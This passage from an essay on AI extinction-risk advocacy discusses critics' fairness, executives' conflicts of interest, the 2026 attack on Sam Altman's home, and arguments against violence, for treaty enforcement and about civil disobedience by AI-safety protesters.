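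The dispute over whether Krier believes in superintelligence is another example. He had anticipated that question in his criticism and said it missed the point. He questioned whether superintelligence had to arrive as a single entity with its own drives. A member of the project still said, based on Krier's economic views, that Krier didn't believe in superintelligence in the member's sense, while admitting, "I don't understand his views that well". The inference might be correct, but it would have been fairer to ask Krier first.

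In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a useful standard, the ideological Turing test. To pass, you have to state your opponents' view so well that people can't tell you from someone who holds it. Mowshowitz candidly tells readers that his list of ten criticisms of Plan A isn't meant to pass. An advocate who wants to do better can send a summary to the critic before publishing it. The project did something similar when it let Ngo criticise the plan before publication. Such criticism also has practical value, because nobody can test the plan in advance and the project depends on opponents to find the mistakes.

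### Warnings from people who sell AI

The heads of AI companies are among the most prominent people warning about AI, and they also profit from it. In June 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed compulsory testing for dangers including biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The subtitle of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Anthropic Armageddon*, calls Amodei's fears convenient for crushing his competition.

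President Trump has raised the opposite puzzle by asking why the companies' leaders would want regulation that, in his view, could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The answer depends on the rule. Compulsory tests may help the leading companies, because a large company can afford a testing department more easily than a small one can. Plan A's requirement to publish training methods would hurt them most, because they have the most valuable secrets. A company's support for mandatory publication is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its support for compulsory tests.

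The leaders' warnings also led to a lawsuit that September. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down. Altman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the rivals made an illegal agreement to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

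The plaintiffs don't claim that AI is safe, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids rivals to agree not to compete. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for a waiver before starting work, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one.

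American courts usually need more than similar public statements to find an illegal agreement, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove one. If they did prove one, good intentions would be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept the danger of competition as a justification. Company leaders who think competition is dangerous therefore have a legal as well as a democratic reason to ask for a public rule instead of making a private deal.

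When people have an interest in what they say, that is a reason to check it, and this applies to more than chief executives. Nonprofits that warn of extinction need donations, and their leaders' reputations depend on the danger being real. Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, joked that he was "an evil lab employee". Companies also fund both sides. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had $125 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group opposing it. Advocates should disclose who pays them and rest their case on evidence that outsiders can examine, because a listener who distrusts Amodei has little reason to be moved by his fears.

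### Whether the warning distracts from present harms

Another common charge is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from existing harms from AI, such as discrimination, and that this suits the companies responsible. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the lack of any recursive self-improvement after 60 years of speculation should make people more sceptical, and that governments should deal with job losses, bias and concentrated computing power now. That description of the evidence soon became outdated, since AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic by the autumn of 2026, but this does not settle whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms.

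*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, those who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance, but the larger third experiment found no such effect.

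This is good evidence about how a few headlines affect individual readers, but weaker evidence about governments and universities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. If a regulator assigns 15 of its 20 investigators to superintelligence, it has only five for everything else, however worried the public is about both.

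The philosopher Lazar defends "anticipatory ethics," the practice of identifying a technology's moral problems early enough to change it. He thinks this is needed when progress is fast, discoveries can spread through society quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some way to influence them. He believes AI meets all four conditions. If it does, waiting for harm before responding could leave it too late.

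He calls the complaint about distraction "wrong on every level", because attention depends partly on political skill and one cause can help another. But he also says that only evidence can show whether two causes compete or help each other, so his reply is more confident than his argument justifies. He makes a better point when he says that future harms might be worse than present ones, and that nobody can find out without studying them.

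Lazar criticises theories in which superintelligence kills everyone regardless of the state of the world, and he wants guidance for the many futures in which humanity survives but society changes irreversibly. He recommends asking what hazards a plausible extension of today's AI would create under present institutions, instead of predicting how everything will turn out. A warning framed this way is more modest and more useful to a legislator. But it may be impossible to check if its condition is never met, so the advocate should still say how likely the condition is, and by when.

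*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current harms and finds most of its steps doubtful. The success of ChatGPT, for example, explains the hype and investment around AI more simply than talk of extinction, which critics blame. The paper accepts that a warning could distract people if it were very abstract, concerned only systems that don't yet exist and explicitly played down current harms. An advocate can easily avoid all three. Incident reports and outside audits would help people whom AI is harming now and give everyone better evidence about whether the larger danger is real.

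## Choosing between law, protest and force

Some critics say that warnings of extinction lead naturally to violence, because people who believe a company may be about to kill everyone have no clear reason to stop at lobbying. Advocates can't simply answer that violence would look bad, because someone who expects to die soon has little reason to care about appearances.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

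Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. No one was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan, who authorities say had come to the city to kill Altman, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with* (2026). Gunfire struck the house a few days later, according to *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's* (Barr, 2026).

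The suspect was carrying a document called "Your Last Warning", which discussed "our impending extinction". It advocated killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The suspect has pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, ABC7 San Francisco reported in July in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

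The Future of Life Institute condemned the violence. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its online forum. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Some people went further and called criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that is likely to set off violence by somebody, though nobody can predict who. Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published three days after the attack, that leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave, and that the leaders of his do. He doesn't think the possible reaction of any "madman" should decide what people may say about important matters. He is right, because the same rule would silence campaigners against war or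 abortion. But advocates can still choose how they talk about individuals, and can explain the danger of superintelligence without calling an executive a murderer.

### Would private violence work?

Yudkowsky believes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, so nobody anywhere should be allowed to build one. Many companies and several countries could try, and stopping one would leave the rest. He writes that if anything happened to Altman, "AI would go on". His practical conclusion is that only a rule covering everyone can remove the danger, and only governments can enforce it.

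He adds that violence makes the rule harder to get, because the public turns against movements that seem to benefit from it. He thinks this reaction makes sense, since leaders could otherwise send out assassins and then disown them. As further evidence, he points to supporters of faster AI who taunt people worried about extinction for not being violent. They wouldn't do this, he says, if they expected the violence to hurt their own side. (A reader pointed out that one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point as his essay.)

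Another reader objected that local setbacks can help even if they don't solve the problem, because closing one leading laboratory might give legislators a few more months. But MIRI estimates that even a halt by the whole United States would gain only about six months. An attack on one executive would gain far less, since the company would appoint another, and the movement could lose the political support that a treaty needs.

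The historical evidence is less clear. One reader who had reviewed research on protest was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work and 90% confident that peaceful protest does. Others questioned this confidence because they suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence and that successful movements play down the violence they used. They also cited the American and Russian revolutions. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in 2011 that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 had succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones, but most of the campaigns they studied aimed to remove a government or win independence.

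Yudkowsky can argue against violence without showing that it always fails. Revolutionaries can win by taking control of a territory and governing it. But people who want a treaty need the American and Chinese governments to inspect each other's data centres for years, and a few private attackers couldn't force them to do that.

### Would it be wrong even if it worked?

Readers of the essay reported that some people had asked whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI. The practical argument can't rule this out, because it is a prediction that would fail if the facts were different. Yudkowsky denied having said that terrorism would be worthwhile and referred people to his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argues there that evolution has made people good at convincing themselves that they are breaking rules for everyone's benefit when they are serving themselves.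 People should therefore distrust a persuasive argument for doing something terrible.

His new essay adds the moral claim that force should follow rules that apply to everyone, so that people can predict and avoid it. He wants Altman to fear only the lawful force of his own country, state, county and city, and only if Altman breaks a rule against building superintelligence that binds everyone. Private attacks don't offer this protection, because an executive can't know which decision will provoke a stranger and can't appeal to a judge if the stranger has the facts wrong.

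Governments can fail this test as well. A Russian reader described laws so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish anyone they choose. Another reader recalled that the English Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules the king had broken. These examples suggest that predictable rules matter more than who enforces them. MIRI's draft treaty would ban some AI research, but its technical body could change which research is forbidden, making the ban less predictable. The draft at least lets researchers ask that body what is allowed.

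The right of self-defence doesn't justify attacks on AI executives. It normally covers force needed to stop an imminent attack when the victim can't get help from the authorities. An executive asleep at home isn't about to kill anybody, and people who fear his company can still go to legislators and courts. Setting fire to his house could also kill his family or a guard.

One reader asked what people should do if governments refuse to act because technology companies have too much influence over them. This is a serious worry, but people who lose a political argument still have lawful options. If losing were enough to justify violence, people on both sides could claim a right to kill. Someone who believed that superintelligence would soon prevent most deaths could blame anyone delaying it for millions of deaths, and attack the people campaigning for a treaty. Each side would be certain of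 its own forecast. Rejecting violence protects both sides, even if neither thinks the other might be right.

Someone who thinks rights give way when the stakes are high enough could imagine an exception to the rule against killing, but it would require knowing that one killing would save everyone and that nothing else could. Nobody knows anything like this about AI, and anyone who felt sure of it would have good reason to doubt their own judgement.

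### The force behind a treaty

A treaty involves force too. A government can fine a company that ignores a ban, seize its computers and eventually arrest its managers. Countries have no police force above them, so a treaty that has to stop every country from building superintelligence must specify what happens if one refuses.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and said that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

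In the 2026 essay, he complains that opponents invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. He had meant that governments should enforce a ban they had already agreed on, and he says a conventional missile would be enough. He calls the taboo against using nuclear weapons first one of the great triumphs since the Second World War. His complaint is fair, since a public threat by governments is very different from a private truck bomb. But critics who say he accepted a risk of nuclear war are also right.

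MIRI's 2025 draft, by Scher and colleagues, turned this idea into treaty terms. It would allow attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, based on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, and the Executive Council would review each attack afterwards.

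Ordinary arms control treaties don't let one member decide to bomb another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member has ten days to answer questions about a suspected violation. The other members can recommend sanctions, and they take grave cases to the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can also report a country to the Security Council.

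Scher and colleagues reply that countries use force anyway. They cite Stuxnet, a computer program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and was reportedly an American and Israeli operation. They also cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They say that treaties often leave the possibility of force unstated, and that stating it would deter violations and make it easier to set limits.

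These precedents show that governments sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that other governments accept their right to do so. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. Article 51 refers to self-defence after an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training an AI model counts as one. A country that never joined the treaty also wouldn't have agreed to let treaty members bomb it.

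The draft's enforcement terms also fall short of Yudkowsky's own standard that a rule should apply to everyone. The United States and China could each block a finding against themselves in the Executive Council, and hardly anyone would dare to bomb either of them. Countries such as Kenya or Chile would have no such protection. Requiring the council's approval before any attack on a smaller country would give that country some protection but slow the response.

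### Whether the threat of war costs too much

Opponents can argue that a treaty meant to save humanity shouldn't risk a war that could kill billions. Yudkowsky considers a hard case in which North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He thinks other governments should say plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because it wouldn't survive the war that followed. He also thinks fear of retaliation shouldn't stop governments from protecting everyone on Earth.

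As a rough calculation, suppose that bombing the data centre has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people. The expected loss is 100 million lives, or 1.25% of a world population of 8 billion. To save lives on average, the attack would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. If the war would kill 5 billion people, the threshold rises to about 3.1 points.

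Someone who thinks the data centre has a 50% chance of producing a lethal superintelligence would conclude that the attack was justified, while a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.55% would expect it to cause more deaths than it prevented.

The possibility of mistaken intelligence weakens the case for an attack. If there is only a 50% chance that the data centre is trying to build superintelligence, the 1.25-point threshold doubles to 2.5 points. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after their governments said it had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. A treaty that permits attacks on "credible evidence" should therefore require independent experts to examine the evidence before an attack whenever there is time.

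Yudkowsky replies that a clear threat makes war less likely because the other side knows what to avoid. He suggests that Germany invaded Poland in 1939 partly because Hitler mistook polite British warnings for weakness. A reader disputed this, saying that Hitler's foreign minister had persuaded him that Britain was bluffing. If so, a clear warning works only if the other side believes it. North Korea itself is a discouraging example, because the United States considered bombing the country's main nuclear site in 1994 but negotiated instead, and North Korea later built nuclear weapons.

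Still, governments already accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent harms smaller than extinction. NATO's members promise to defend one another against Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons, and most of them think this promise makes war less likely. People who support NATO can't reject an AI treaty merely because it includes a threat of force. They can reasonably ask for better evidence of the danger, because experts may disagree about what a data centre is doing, whereas everyone can recognise an invasion.

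### Hunger strikes and blockades

People who think lobbying is too slow can also protest. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Two others fasted for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind's office in London. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, wanted the company's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that it would stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading companies did the same.

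A hunger strike breaks no law and endangers only the strikers, but it puts pressure on someone else. Mohandas Gandhi, who fasted many times, thought people should fast only against those who cared about them, and only to reform them, not to extort concessions. By that standard, Anthropic was a fairly suitable target. Scher and colleagues quote its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10–25%, so he already shared some of the strikers' fears. A year later he and Hassabis publicly supported cooperation to slow AI development, though this doesn't show that the fasts influenced them. Campaigners should be wary of praising hunger strikes too warmly, because a frightened young supporter might copy them and suffer lasting harm.

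Members of another group, Stop AI, broke the law by blocking the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office in 2024 and 2025. Police arrested several of them, and prosecutors brought charges. The defendants wanted to argue that they had acted out of necessity, to prevent a greater harm. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage while Altman was speaking and served him with a subpoena to testify at their trial.

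American courts seldom accept this defence from protesters. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected it for people who had obstructed a tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador. The court said that the obstruction wouldn't have stopped the policy, and that the protesters could always have appealed to Congress. The decision doesn't bind California's state courts, but the defence has the same weaknesses for people who blockade one AI company. They would stop work for a morning at most, and they can still ask legislators for a ban.

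### Civil disobedience with a short deadline

Illegal protest can be morally justified even when it has no legal defence. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. In his account, protesters accept the legal penalty, which shows that they respect the law in general. He thought they should normally try lawful appeals first and reserve civil disobedience for clear and serious injustice.

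A peaceful blockade by people who give their names and wait for the police meets Rawls's conditions of publicity, non-violence and acceptance of the penalty, but his requirement of a clear injustice is harder to meet. Rawls had in mind wrongs such as denying a minority the vote, which people can recognise from principles they already share. The claim that an AI company is endangering everyone rests on a disputed forecast. Protesters could appeal instead to the right not to be put in serious danger without consent, which most people accept, though a sceptic will still deny that the danger is serious.

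A short deadline mainly affects the last condition, that civil disobedience should be a last resort. If AI could automate its own research by the end of 2028, which Kokotajlo thinks is about as likely as not, campaigners can't spend ten years on petitions before they try anything else. Rawls thought it was enough that earlier appeals had failed and more would probably be useless, even if some lawful options remained. He also allowed that some cases might be so extreme that people needn't try lawful means first.

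Lawful appeals about AI haven't clearly failed, given ControlAI's success with parliamentarians and the British prime minister's call for an international agreement. A deadline makes it reasonable to protest while these appeals continue, but it doesn't show that the appeals are useless. Protesters who rely on a deadline should say what they have already tried and what result from legislators would make them stop. Otherwise, anyone with an alarming enough forecast could use it to justify skipping lawful appeals.

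A deadline also makes a protester's willingness to accept the penalty weaker evidence of good faith. Someone who expects the world to end in three years believes they give up less by risking a ten-year sentence. For the same reason, the threat of prison may do less to restrain them.

The requirement of non-violence doesn't weaken as the deadline approaches, because the forecast may still be wrong and a killing can't be undone. If a blockade turns out to rest on a mistaken forecast, the company has lost a morning's work and can recover damages in court.
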